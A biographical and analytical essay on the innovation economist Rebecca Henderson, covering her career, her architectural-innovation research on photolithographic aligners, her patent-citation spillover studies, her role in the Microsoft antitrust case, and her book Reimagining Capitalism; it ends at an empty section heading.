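# The career and ideas of the innovation economist Rebecca Henderson

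## Education, appointments and public roles

Rebecca M. Henderson is an economist at Harvard University who studies how firms respond when technology changes. She holds the John and Natty McArthur University Professorship and works mainly at Harvard Business School, which she joined in 2009 after 21 years at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Management scholars know her best for a 1990 article with Kim Clark on "architectural innovation", which changes how a product's components fit together but leaves the components largely the same. General readers are more likely to know her for *Reimagining Capitalism in a World on Fire* (2020), a book on what business can do about social and environmental problems. In a 2019 chapter, she, Iain Cockburn and Scott Stern argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, may be a new way of inventing things.

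Much of this work concerns why organizations find it so hard to change. According to Harvard Magazine's *Rebecca Henderson co-directs the Business and Environment Initiative at HBS*, she began her career on that question, and part of the answer is "overload", meaning that people are so busy with what is urgent that they never plan for later. In the *Declaration Of Rebecca M. Henderson*, written for a federal court in 2000, she described her subject as "persistence in patterns of behavior" and said that she compares economic incentives with organizational constraints as explanations for it. From outside, a firm that passes up a new technology because investing in it would lose money can look identical to one whose habits and structure keep it from making a profitable investment.

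### What economists of innovation study

The economics of innovation studies where new products and techniques come from, who pays for the research behind them, and who receives the gains. Much of Henderson's work in the field concerns incumbents, which are companies already selling in a market when a new technology or rival arrives. Economists want to understand why incumbents often lose to newcomers despite having the customers, the engineers and usually the money.

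Another part of the field deals with knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one inventor's knowledge gives to others who did not pay for it. Suppose a drug company spends years working out that an enzyme controls blood pressure. Once it publishes the finding, its rivals can read it and start from there. This is good for patients, but the company bears the whole cost and collects only part of the benefit, so it has reason to do less research than society would want. Economists use this argument to justify public funding of science, and its strength depends on how large the spillovers are and how far they spread.

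Economists rely heavily on patents to study how knowledge spreads, because most of that movement leaves no record. A patent is a dated public document that gives the inventors' names and places of residence, usually an owner, and a list of references to earlier patents. Economists treat these references, called patent citations, as evidence that knowledge passed from one inventor to another. With enough citations, they can test, for instance, whether inventors draw more on work done nearby. The measure is crude because firms keep many inventions secret and patent examiners add some of the references themselves, so a citation does not prove that the later inventor had heard of the earlier one. Henderson's patent studies with Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg use this kind of evidence, but she has never relied on it alone. In her declaration, she also mentions detailed work on the history of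 particular technologies and the internal workings of firms.

### From engineering to economics

Henderson was born in London in 1960. She earned a bachelor of science in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1981 and received its award for the outstanding female graduate of that year. According to an old MIT faculty page, she then returned to London and worked for two years as an analyst at the management consultancy McKinsey and Company.

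In 1983 Henderson started a doctorate in business economics at Harvard. According to the curriculum vitae she attached to her declaration, she spent the summer of 1984 in strategic planning at General Electric, the summer of 1985 as a research assistant with Kim Clark, and the summer of 1986 back at McKinsey. The job with Clark mattered most, since he became her co-author on the 1990 article. She finished in 1988 with a thesis called *The Failure of Established Firms in the Face of Technological Change*, a study of companies that made photolithographic alignment equipment. These machines line up a patterned mask with a silicon wafer so that light can print a circuit on the wafer.

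Her engineering degree was presumably useful for such a thesis, and she continued to publish on engineering for a time. In 1990 and 1991 she published joint papers on manufacturing gallium arsenide chips and on the cost of making aircraft parts from composites.

### MIT Sloan, 1988 to 2009

MIT Sloan hired Henderson as an assistant professor in 1988. She spent 1992–93 as a visitor at Stanford's business school, returned to MIT as the Robert Noyce Associate Professor, received tenure in 1995 and visited Harvard Business School in 1996–97. In 1999 she became the Eastman Kodak LFM Professor of Management. Some biographies, including Harvard Gazette's *Two named University Professors* (2011) and Climate One's *Rebecca Henderson*, date that appointment to 1998. Her own CV, which she submitted in April 2000, soon after the appointment, gives 1999, as does Amgen's 2009 announcement that she had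 joined its board.

From the first year on, her main course was technology strategy, which used economic theory to explain how competition unfolds in technology-intensive industries. She also taught a shorter version to managers, most of them senior. She was runner-up for Teacher of the Year eight times between 1990 and 1999 and won in 2001. She also ran the school's strategy group, and from 1995 to 2000 she headed the strategy department of the journal *Management Science*.

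Henderson also consulted for some of the largest American companies and for internet startups. In her declaration, she described consulting and executive teaching as a chance to test her ideas in real settings. That is reasonable, but it also means that companies of the kind she studies were paying her for advice.

Her other long-standing affiliation is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit organization, also in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of its researchers are professors who keep their university jobs, meet at its conferences and circulate early versions of their papers through its working-paper series. According to her CV, Henderson was a research fellow there from 1990 to 1995 and has been a research associate since. The NBER generally reserves the second title for scholars with tenure, which she received in 1995. Harvard University's *Rebecca Henderson*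 and several other pages call her a "research fellow", while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Rebecca M. Henderson* uses her current title, "research associate".

### The Microsoft case

In 1999 the US Department of Justice retained Henderson as an expert in its antitrust suit against Microsoft, to advise on the remedy the court should order if it ruled against the company. By the time she filed her declaration, dated 28 April 2000, the trial judge had found that Microsoft held a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. She argued for splitting Microsoft into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications such as Office. The economists Paul Romer and Carl Shapiro filed declarations on the same remedy, and she endorsed their conclusions.

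The argument starts from what the court called the applications barrier to entry. People buy the operating system that runs the programs they want, and developers write programs for the system people already have, so a new operating system can hardly get started. Middleware, which is software that sits between the operating system and other programs, threatens this barrier because programs written for it can run on any system that supports it. Netscape's web browser might have become middleware, and Microsoft moved against it. As a result, Henderson reported, Netscape's share of browser use fell from 48% to 19% between August 1998 and April 2000, while the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer rose from 49% to 69%.

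She argued that splitting Microsoft would change the incentives of Office's owners. Microsoft had reason to keep Office away from rival operating systems, whereas an independent applications company would want to sell it for every system that had users. Office might even become middleware itself. She thought the alternative, having a court supervise Microsoft's conduct for years, would work badly because anticompetitive conduct is hard to detect in time and a monopolist can always think of new tactics. She also wanted conduct rules, but only for a transition period ending three years after the split.

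Henderson listed programs hosted on servers, handheld computers and wireless phones among the technologies that might one day threaten Windows, but she conceded that any such threat was "undoubtedly a long way off".

Microsoft differed from the firms in her thesis. It was an incumbent that saw the new technology coming and responded forcefully, so only one of her two usual explanations, incentives, applied. This document was also written for one side of a lawsuit.

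The judge ordered the break-up in June 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. The Justice Department then negotiated a settlement that did not break up Microsoft. Under the Tunney Act, the public may comment on such settlements before a court approves them. In her *Microsoft Tunney Act Comment* (2002), Henderson, now writing independently, told the department, her former client, that the settlement did "almost nothing" to repair the harm. She objected most strongly to a clause that tied Microsoft's duties to kinds of middleware for which it already had its own product, a definition that would have excluded the first Netscape browser. Worse, in her view, the terms gave Microsoft a reason to build new middleware directly into Windows and never release it separately. The court approved most of the settlement later that year. A footnote to the comment implies that Henderson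 was never called to testify, so she contributed to the case only in writing.

### Harvard from 2009

Henderson joined Harvard Business School as the Senator John Heinz Professor of Environmental Management. She taught leadership and corporate accountability, as well as a field seminar, "Building Green Businesses". She and her colleague Forest Reinhardt directed the school's new Business and Environment Initiative, a group of more than 40 faculty members. According to the Harvard Gazette, she argued at the time that nobody could deal with environmental problems without the private sector, and that companies could take part at a profit. In May 2011 she joined an advisory board at the US Department of Commerce that guided a study of American competitiveness and innovation.

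On 27 September 2011 Harvard made Henderson the John and Natty McArthur University Professor. A University Professorship is the highest honor Harvard gives a member of its faculty. The university created these chairs in 1935 for scholars whose work crosses disciplines. Robbins, in *Henderson, Melton Named University Professors*, counted 22 other holders when Henderson and the stem-cell researcher Douglas Melton received theirs, and more recent biographies give a total of 25. Henderson's chair is named after a former dean of the business school and his wife. She remained in the school's General Management and Strategy units.

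The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, elected her a corresponding fellow in 2017. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2018 and lists her under business, corporate and philanthropic leadership rather than economics.

### Company boards

For most of this period Henderson was also a company director. She joined the board of IDEXX Laboratories, which makes diagnostic tests for veterinarians, in 2003 and once chaired its nominating and governance committee, according to Amgen's *Rebecca M. Henderson*. Amgen, the biotechnology company, appointed her to its board on 9 July 2009, within weeks of her move to Harvard. She has since left both boards, although old biographies still list them. Amgen's *Proxy Statement* (2020) announced that she would not stand for re-election in May 2020. In February 2021 she told IDEXX that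 she would retire after the annual meeting on 12 May, and IDEXX's *Form 8-K* (2021) stated that she was not leaving because of any disagreement with the company. In IDEXX's *Proxy Statement* (2021) the chair of the board thanked her for nearly 18 years of service and singled out her knowledge of how "purpose-driven firms" innovate, which by then was her main subject.

The two terms add up to almost 29 years, but they overlap and span only 18. Women's Forum's *Rebecca Henderson*, a speaker biography, probably uses the total when it cites "more than twenty-five years" of experience on major public boards.

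Henderson also joined the board of the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research center, in 1999. She was a director of the construction company Linbeck from 2000 to 2004 and of the chip maker Ember from 2001 to 2009. Harvard lists her on the board of Ceres, a nonprofit that presses investors and companies on sustainability.

### Present post

The latest biographies of Henderson, including the one from the Women's Forum, list her as holding the McArthur chair. They are undated, but they mention that her book was shortlisted for a 2020 prize, so they were written in 2020 or later. There is no sign that she has given up the chair. Harvard University describes her MBA course, Reimagining Capitalism, as one of the most popular electives in the program. The university has also offered two short online courses under her name. The course listings are also undated, so they do not show whether she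 is teaching the elective in the 2026–27 academic year.

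## Why established firms fail and how knowledge spreads

The companies in Henderson's thesis kept losing their market to newcomers whose machines used almost the same parts. Scholars usually divided innovations into incremental ones, which refine an existing design and tend to favor incumbents, and radical ones, which rest on different science or engineering and tend to hurt incumbents. This division could not explain the companies' losses. Henderson and Clark (1990) argued in *Architectural Innovation* that it misses an important case, in which changes look modest but severely damage incumbents.

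Xerox invented the core technologies of plain-paper copying. But when rivals brought out smaller, more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, and for years it made its radios under license from RCA.

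### Components and architecture

Henderson and Clark distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a firm needs to design a product. Component knowledge is about the parts and the core concept behind each, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan. Architectural knowledge is about how the parts work together. An innovation can upset either kind of knowledge, both or neither, which gives four types of innovation. Their main example is a company that makes large ceiling fans, but they use the telephone to illustrate modular innovation, which upsets only component knowledge.

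| | Core concepts reinforced | Core concepts overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Links between components unchanged** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular: a digital dialing device replaces an analog one in a telephone |
| **Links between components changed** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

The portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control system, and the company knows how to make all of them. But the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and everything is smaller. Motor size, blade dimensions and airflow affect one another in new ways, and the weight of the housing may start to affect the blade's performance. An architectural innovation often begins with a change to one component, perhaps in its size, and remains architectural as long as the core concepts stay the same.

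Henderson and Clark present the four types as matters of degree, so an innovation can be more or less architectural. This is sensible, but it makes the idea harder to test, because two researchers could reasonably classify the same machine as different types.

### How a firm misreads a new design

Early in a technology's life, nobody agrees on what the product should look like. The first cars ran on gasoline, steam or electricity, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Eventually an industry settles on a "dominant design", and engineers stop revisiting the basic choices. From then on, a firm gains more by improving the parts than by studying other ways to arrange them. It still needs its architectural knowledge, but that knowledge becomes part of its daily routines.

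Some of this knowledge ends up in the firm's communication channels. If the motor designers and the blade designers report to the same supervisor and meet every week, that is because the firm has learned that motor and blade affect each other. Engineers also develop information filters, which means they learn what they can ignore. The designers of a fan's controller may need to know a lot about the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials. Engineers develop problem-solving strategies too. If they have usually made fans quieter by working on the motor and its housing, they will look there first the next time. All these habits save effort, and after a while people follow them without thinking.

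Engineers can hardly overlook a radical innovation, because they plainly lack the skills for it. An architectural innovation is easier to miss, because they recognize every component and may conclude that they understand the product. The motor and blade designers keep meeting each week and don't find out that they have been discussing the wrong things until a design fails. According to Henderson and Clark, aircraft makers had this problem with the jet engine. They knew they had to learn about jets but did not see how differently the engine would interact with the rest of the plane, and their mistake helped Boeing become the industry's leader.

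After a firm recognizes the change, it must work out which habits to drop while it still depends on others. A newcomer also has to learn the new architecture, but it has no old structure to take apart. In the 1970s, one carmaker used its standard methods to design an engine hood in a new high-strength steel, and in tests the hood vibrated with the engine. The engineers discovered that the methods had always worked for ordinary steel without anyone fully understanding why.

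### The aligner industry

Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from a two-year field study of photolithographic aligners, the chip-making machines Henderson studied in her thesis. The study includes research costs and sales for every product-development project from 1962 to 1986, and interviews with more than a hundred people. The participants then checked the written histories of their own companies.

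Throughout the period, aligners used the same core concepts: visible light, a lens or similar device to focus it, an optical alignment system, and a mechanism to hold the mask and wafer in place. Radical alternatives such as X-ray and electron-beam machines had not yet reached full-scale production. Henderson later described the optical method's "unexpectedly long old age" in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994). Even so, the industry went through four architectural changes, and a different company took the lead each time.

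| Generation | What was new | Largest seller | Other leading firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | Mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | Kasper, 17% |
| Proximity aligner | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors scan the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area of the wafer after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10%; Canon, 9%; Kasper, 7% |
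| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses and a fresh alignment at each site | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

These are shares of all inflation-adjusted sales up to 1986. The last row is the least reliable because the newest steppers had only just come on the market. No leader in one generation took more than 21% of sales in the next, and in nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new machine.

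Henderson and Clark examine the case of Kasper Instruments most closely. In 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, and that year it introduced the first one that could also work in proximity mode, which leaves a small gap between the mask and the wafer. Pressing the two together can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, and the gap avoids both.

The difficulty lay in the mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. On a contact machine, it separates them only while the operator lines them up. They touch during exposure, which keeps them parallel, so the mechanism's accuracy hardly matters. On a proximity machine, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel to the wafer, throughout exposure. Its ability to do this depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated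 the new aligner as a routine extension of its product line and made only slight changes to the mechanism.

When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed wafer-processing errors, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with its contact machines. Canon then introduced its own proximity aligner. A team at Kasper evaluated it using the company's criteria for contact aligners, which gave no weight to Canon's redesigned gap mechanism, and concluded that it was "merely a copy" of a Kasper machine. Nearly half the aligners Kasper sold from 1974 onward had a proximity mode, but customers rarely used it. The company left the industry in 1981.

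GCA also began by calling its rival's machine, Nikon's stepper, a copy. It could not catch up even after it understood the threat, because its engineers worked in departments organized by component, and few of them were responsible for how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine, which was the source of Nikon's advantage. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each component of the stepper would improve, but they did not foresee the combined effect of these improvements.

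This evidence does not prove that architecture alone brought these companies down, and Henderson and Clark do not claim that it did. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and it changed its top managers several times. It also did not know how to build a steadier gap mechanism, which is component knowledge, so even the central case is not purely architectural. And the people interviewed in 1987 and 1988 already knew which companies had won. Still, bad management does not easily explain why engineers at two companies thought a rival's better machine was essentially the same as their own.

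### Too little investment, or too little to show for it

Henderson's other usual explanation for why incumbents fail is incentives. A company with a profitable product gains less from a new one, because some of the new sales replace its old sales. But it may also want to move early to keep rivals out. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, a study of hard-disk manufacturers, Igami (2011) calls these forces cannibalization and preemption, and adds that incumbents and newcomers may also have different innovation costs.

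In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (1993), Henderson used the aligner data to compare this explanation with the organizational one. Both theories usually predict that incumbents will dominate incremental innovation and newcomers will dominate radical innovation, so knowing which firms succeeded isn't enough to tell which theory is right.

Her solution depends on two meanings of "radical". An innovation is radical in the economic sense, roughly, if it makes the old products uncompetitive, and radical in the organizational sense if it makes a firm's knowledge and routines obsolete. AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, a reader's summary of the article, explains that the aligner innovations were all incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organizational sense. For those innovations, the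 two theories make separate predictions. Incentives should lead incumbents to spend more than newcomers, and organizational problems should make that spending less productive.

Henderson found support for both. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than newcomers'.

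She also concluded that if organization matters, a test of incentives that ignores it will give spurious or noisy results. For example, if an incumbent spends twice as much as a newcomer but gets half as much from each dollar, the two would produce equally good machines. An economist who looked only at the machines might infer that both firms had the same incentive to invest.

The result suggests that a larger research budget would not have been enough for a company in Kasper's position. But none of the aligner innovations was radical in the economic sense, so the data cannot show whether incumbents hold back when a new product would wipe out their existing business, which is the case that matters most to the incentive theory.

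### Does knowledge stay local?

Henderson also measured how knowledge travels between inventors while she was studying how it gets stuck inside firms. Economists had long suspected that knowledge travels best over short distances, which would help explain why places like Silicon Valley exist. In 1991 the economist Paul Krugman objected that nobody could measure such flows. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson used patent citations to measure them.

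A simple count of local citations would be misleading. Detroit patents often cite other Detroit patents, but many inventors there work on cars, and car patents tend to cite other car patents. The three economists used controls to account for this. They found later patents that cited a chosen set of patents, leaving out those with the same owner as the patent being cited. They matched each citing patent with a control from the same technology class, filed within a month of it. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the patent being cited.

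Suppose 10% of the citing patents come from the same metropolitan area as the original patent, and 4% of the controls do. The 4% reflects where people do that kind of work anyway. The other six percentage points are evidence that being nearby helps knowledge spread.

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson found that citations were more local than the controls, most clearly at the metropolitan level. The effect faded very slowly. They found no evidence that more "basic" inventions spread faster than others.

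The method depends on the quality of the controls, and in 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued that they were poor. There were only about 400 technology classes, each covering many different things. *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Geographic Localization of Knowledge Flows* (Blit and Packalen, 2019) gives the example of computer processors. Inventors in San Francisco lean toward processor architecture, and those in Austin toward checking the dependencies between instructions. A San Francisco architecture patent will therefore tend to cite others from San Francisco even if knowledge travels freely. If the control patent comes from Austin, the difference looks like a local spillover.

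Thompson and Fox-Kean instead matched patents by subclass, of which there were more than 100,000. They also required each control to share a subclass with the original patent. The state and metropolitan effects disappeared. The country-level effect held up, according to *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, AcaWiki's summary of their article.

Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, praised their critics' careful data work but disputed some key assumptions and the interpretation of the results. Among other things, they argued that there is no systematic evidence that patents in the same subclass are a closer technological match. They also argued that many patents have no eligible control at that level, and that dropping those patents could make the bias worse.

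The second argument is somewhat convincing. *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Murata, Nakajima and colleagues, 2013) found a control for 60% of citing patents when matching by class, but for only 19% when matching by subclass. If Thompson and Fox-Kean's sample shrank similarly, their result is based on a minority of citations.

Murata and colleagues also questioned the use of state and city borders, which tre ​ats New Haven and Los Angeles as equally far from Boston, and measured distances instead. Citations clustered in more than 70% of technology classes with class-level controls and in about a third with the stricter controls. Under the stricter controls, citations were also unusually spread out in more than a tenth of classes. Pooling all the classes, as Thompson and Fox-Kean did, can therefore hide the clustering in some of them.

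By then Thompson himself had found local effects with another method. *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (Thompson, 2006) compared the citations inventors put in their patents with those examiners added to the same patents. The examiners' citations make a good control because they concern the same invention. American inventors' citations were 25% more likely than examiners' citations to be to a patent from the same state or metropolitan area as the citing patent.

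Blit and Packalen used software to map about five million patents by the similarity of their wording. Even within a single subclass, patents with more similar wording were more likely to come from the same place, so neither side in the 2005 dispute had fully adequate controls. The local effect remained when Blit and Packalen chose controls by similarity of wording.

Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück (2023), in *Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers*, avoided the need for matched controls by studying 1,621 patents for which one inventor had died between the application and the grant, while at least one co-inventor in another city was still alive. They compared citations to the same patents from different places, so differences in technology cannot explain the result. The patents received 26% fewer citations from within 20 miles of the dead inventor than from within 20 miles of the living ones.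 Some knowledge seems to spread because the inventor is nearby to talk to.

A more basic doubt is that a citation may show only that two inventions are similar, because the main legal purpose of citations is to limit what a patent covers. Blit and Packalen describe a 2018 study in which Arora and colleagues examined citations to patents they considered too late to have been a source of knowledge. These citations were just as local as the rest. If that is right, clustering in citations is weak evidence of who learned from whom. The study of deaths is the hardest result to reconcile with this view, since losing one inventor should not change where similar technology is located.

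### Drug research with Iain Cockburn

In the 1990s Henderson extended her work on research productivity inside firms and the knowledge that reaches them from outside to the pharmaceutical industry. Her main collaborator was the economist Iain Cockburn, later a co-author of the chapter on deep learning. Their 1996 article "Scale, Scope, and Spillovers" examines whether productivity in drug discovery comes from the size of a company's research effort, its variety, or what the company learns from others. "Measuring Competence?" (1994) examines differences between the companies. Their other joint papers cover competition between drug companies, the tension between basic and applied research, and the contribution of publicly funded science.

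By the early 2000s, MIT said her current research focused on pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. In 2003 she returned to Kasper's problem, this time among drug companies, in an article with Sarah Kaplan and Fiona Murray. They studied how much the companies' response to biotechnology depended on whether senior managers recognized its importance.

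## Reimagining Capitalism and her later revision of it

In the 2000s Henderson turned from studying why companies find it hard to change to studying why the whole economy does. Her brother, an environmental journalist, had been sending her papers on climate change, and then she saw Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. In a 2020 Harvard Magazine interview, *Ask a Harvard Professor with Rebecca Henderson*, she recalled wondering why she was teaching MBA students at all. Friends at environmental organizations told her to stay where she was. Big energy companies had started coming to MIT for advice on how climate change would affect their business, and she specialized in helping large companies do new things.

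A conference she hosted on energy innovation changed her view of the problem. Economists compared how innovation had taken off in agriculture, chemicals, computers and other industries, and in most of them the first big customer was the government. The Defense Department, for example, bought early computers when nobody else could afford them. Clean electricity lacked such a customer, and households can't tell it from dirty electricity. Like nearly all economists, Henderson concluded that governments should put a price on carbon. She assumed that big companies would lobby for one, since climate change threatened their business too. Hardly any did, which got her interested in politics.

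In 2012 she started her MBA course, Reimagining Capitalism, with 28 students. According to *Reimagining Capitalism* (2019), an Aspen Institute interview with her, nearly 400 applied the next year, and by 2019 she and her colleague George Serafeim had about 300 students in the class. Her 2020 book shares the course's name and many of its cases.

### When profit serves the public

In *Reimagining Capitalism in a World on Fire*, Henderson (2020) traces much of today's environmental damage, inequality and political decay to the belief that a company's only duty is to maximize "shareholder value", the returns to its owners. She sets out three arguments that Milton Friedman and his Chicago colleagues gave for this belief. First, competitive markets use resources efficiently, so companies that chase profit make society richer. Second, markets leave people free to choose their work and their politics.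 Third, managers look after other people's money, so they should do what the owners want, which is usually to make more of it.

The first argument holds only under certain conditions. Economists showed in the 1950s and 1960s that maximizing shareholder returns maximizes public welfare if companies compete freely, nobody colludes or has private information, and prices include the harm that production does to others. Henderson adds that everyone needs enough schooling and health care to take part, and that companies must not write the rules in their own favor. She thinks modern American capitalism meets none of these conditions.

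Her opening example is Daraprim, a drug that treats complications of AIDS. In September 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals raised its price from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. Each tablet cost about $1 to make, so Turing's margin rose about sixtyfold, from $12.50 to $749. Turing had no competitor to undercut it and drive the price back toward $1, and its customers were too ill to go without the drug. Turing's chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said that if he had the chance again he would probably raise the price further, because profit for shareholders was his "primary duty".

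The Daraprim case is a good example of a market without competition, but it is weaker evidence against Friedman. When Henderson introduces him, she quotes his statement that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, but stops before his requirement of open and free competition, without deception or fraud. Friedman could therefore reply that the solution in the Daraprim case is a second manufacturer.

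Coal is a better example for her argument, because more competition would not help. In the interview with Harvard Magazine, she cited research that $10 worth of coal-fired electricity does at least $8 of harm to people's health and another $8 to the climate, which makes its real cost about $26. If coal power sells for 12 cents a kilowatt-hour and solar power for 18, buyers will choose coal. Including the harm would raise the price of coal power to about 31 cents, and they would choose solar.

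### The five parts of the remedy

Henderson proposes five changes in *Reimagining Capitalism*, and according to a review in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, she spends most of the book showing by example how they could happen.

Henderson starts with shared value, which is profit made by solving a social or environmental problem. A company that uses less energy and water cuts its costs, and one that cleans up its supply chain runs less risk of a scandal or a shortage. One of her cases is Unilever, where a brand manager for Lipton worked for years to make its tea more sustainable. In Harvard University's *Fighting Climate Change Requires a New Capitalism*, she said that every firm where people had looked for such opportunities had found "money lying on the floor". Economists tend to doubt claims like this because they expect that someone would already have picked the money up. Henderson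 can answer them better than most, having spent years documenting companies that missed profitable changes because their people had learned to look elsewhere. Still, case studies cannot support a claim about every firm.

Purpose comes next, meaning a goal beyond profit that managers visibly act on. Henderson expects it to work through the employees. If they believe in the goal, they put more into the work and trust one another more, and the company can then make changes that its rivals fail to make. But words alone won't convince them. In his second week as chief executive of the waste company Norsk Gjenvinning, Erik Osmundsen found that firms across the Norwegian industry were dumping hazardous waste or shipping it abroad under false labels. He fired half the senior managers, warned customers about their legal risk and asked regulators for tougher rules, so that dishonest rivals could not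 undercut him. Henderson told the podcast Wonder Cabinet in May 2026 that he received death threats and that his children needed police guards. In her view, this convinced his employees that he meant what he said. Many left, but she says the company is now the largest of its kind in Norway.

Finance is the third part. A company that trains its staff reports the cost this year, but the benefit comes later and may never appear separately in the accounts. Investors who see only the cost may sell. The European describes Henderson's hope that environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures will give investors the data they lack and make them more patient. This should work where good behavior eventually pays, but better accounts will only make it clearer when it never does.

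The fourth part is cooperation, because some problems are unprofitable for any company to solve alone. Henderson's example is palm oil, an ingredient in many foods and cosmetics that is often grown on cleared forest. Sustainable palm oil costs more, and shoppers won't pay the difference. A company that switches alone therefore loses ground to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everyone switch. Some of the world's largest buyers tried to agree to buy only sustainable oil, and for a while Henderson thought that might work. By 2020 she had decided that self-regulation could make "a great deal of progress" but was "probably not the answer". The companies had developed ways to check what growers were doing, and had learned that sustainable methods could even be cheaper on large plantations. But it was hard to hold dozens of multinationals to a promise when they rewarded junior managers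 for quarterly results. It was even harder to change what small farmers did. Henderson had heard that a family in Indonesia could send its children to college by clearing a couple of acres of jungle. The companies found that they needed a government to make the rules binding on everyone.

The last part is rebuilding government and democracy. "Free markets need free politics," Henderson said on a podcast from Fork Films (2020). She wants a carbon price, a higher minimum wage, and more spending on education and health care. In the prologue to the book she writes that changing the rules is the only long-run solution, so the other four parts matter largely as ways of getting there. She therefore needs companies to lobby for rules that would restrain them. This is a strange thing to count on, since, as her own book reports, fossil fuel companies spent more than a billion dollars lobbying against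 emissions controls after the Paris climate agreement of December 2015. Henderson admits the difficulty. She wants business in politics only for "the greater good", and she relies on employees and the public to notice when companies have other aims. She cites Denmark as a hopeful precedent, because employers there began working with unions and the government about a century ago out of fear that society was falling apart.

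### Why good management spreads slowly

Henderson also needs evidence that companies can treat people well and survive, and she relies on a finding about productivity. She repeated it in a lecture on 28 October 2025, which Harvard Divinity School's *RPL Explores Relationship Between Inner Work and Outer Change* reproduces in full. In the average industry, plants at the 90th percentile of productivity produce more than twice as much as plants at the 10th percentile from the same inputs. In one comparison of airline kitchens, the best produced three times as much food as the worst.

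Henderson said that economists hated this result and that she was among those who spent years trying to explain it away. They considered mismeasurement, differences in workers' skills and weak competition, but these explained little. She attributes most of the gap to management practices: treating everyone with respect, training them intensively, promoting on merit, sharing information and letting people make decisions.

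That explanation is less certain than the gap itself. Her list also includes "high-powered incentives", which even a strict believer in shareholder value would adopt, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from dignity and trust. Companies with good managers may also be more likely to adopt the whole list.

Henderson and the MIT economist Robert Gibbons offered a reason why rivals often don't copy these practices, even when they work well. The practices depend on relational contracts, which are informal understandings that no court enforces and that hold because both sides value their future dealings. Suppose a manager makes an unwritten promise to pay each worker a $5,000 bonus for ideas that cut costs. Breaking the promise would save $5,000 per worker once. If each worker's trust is worth $3,000 a year, the manager does better to pay, as long as the relationship will last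 about two more years. But if the workers suspect that the owners will sell the plant next spring, they have no reason to believe the promise, and they keep their ideas to themselves.

Gibbons and Henderson called this the problem of credibility, and added a problem of clarity. Even honest people need time to agree on what a promise covers. They have to work out, for example, whether an idea counts if it cuts costs by making a colleague's job harder, and what happens to someone whose idea fails. No manual can cover every such case in advance, so a competitor can know exactly what a successful company does and still be unable to reproduce it.

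Henderson estimated in the lecture that a company changing its management this way faces two or three years of lower profits. She also said the effect on productivity is huge but the effect on profit may not be, because good pay and training cost money. This is more modest than the claim in an online course description on her website that responsible companies perform "just as well if not better" than those driven only by profit. Her new claim that managing this way comes with "every guarantee that you can survive" is still too strong, because no style of management can guarantee survival.

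### Bebchuk's objection

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement of what a corporation is for, in which 181 executives promised to run their companies for the benefit of all "stakeholders", including customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Henderson took the statement as a sign that minds were changing fast, though she also quoted the reply from the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors: "Accountability to everyone means accountability to no one."

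Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School thought the promise would change very little. *Stakeholder capitalism* (Moore, 2020) summarizes his debate with Henderson about it on a Fortune podcast in November 2020. Bebchuk called the talk "largely cosmetic". He had found that many of the executives signed without asking their boards, because they didn't expect the statement to change how they ran their companies. He had also found that executives rarely give weight to stakeholders other than shareholders in their decisions, since they gain little by it. He said many of those decisions involve real trade-offs. He added that governments may be slow to act partly because they expect business to step in.

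Henderson agreed that nobody should rely on executives to do good without an incentive, and she did not dispute that faith in business might delay reform. But she argued that decades of attention to shareholders had left untried many actions that would benefit everyone. Where companies do face trade-offs, she said, they often have a collective problem, since all of them lose if the climate breaks down or wages fall below what people can live on. She thought new corporate goals would make "an enormous difference" even without an overhaul of corporate governance.

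Bebchuk has the stronger argument on that last point. If only shareholders can remove an executive, then a new goal without new accountability depends on goodwill, and he had evidence that goodwill achieved little. Henderson almost certainly knew about the problem. Henderson and Serafeim's (2018) syllabus for their course, *Reimagining Capitalism*, had assigned a paper by Bebchuk and two colleagues on the incentives of large investors and required students to write about the limits of what a single company can do.

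### "A major mistake"

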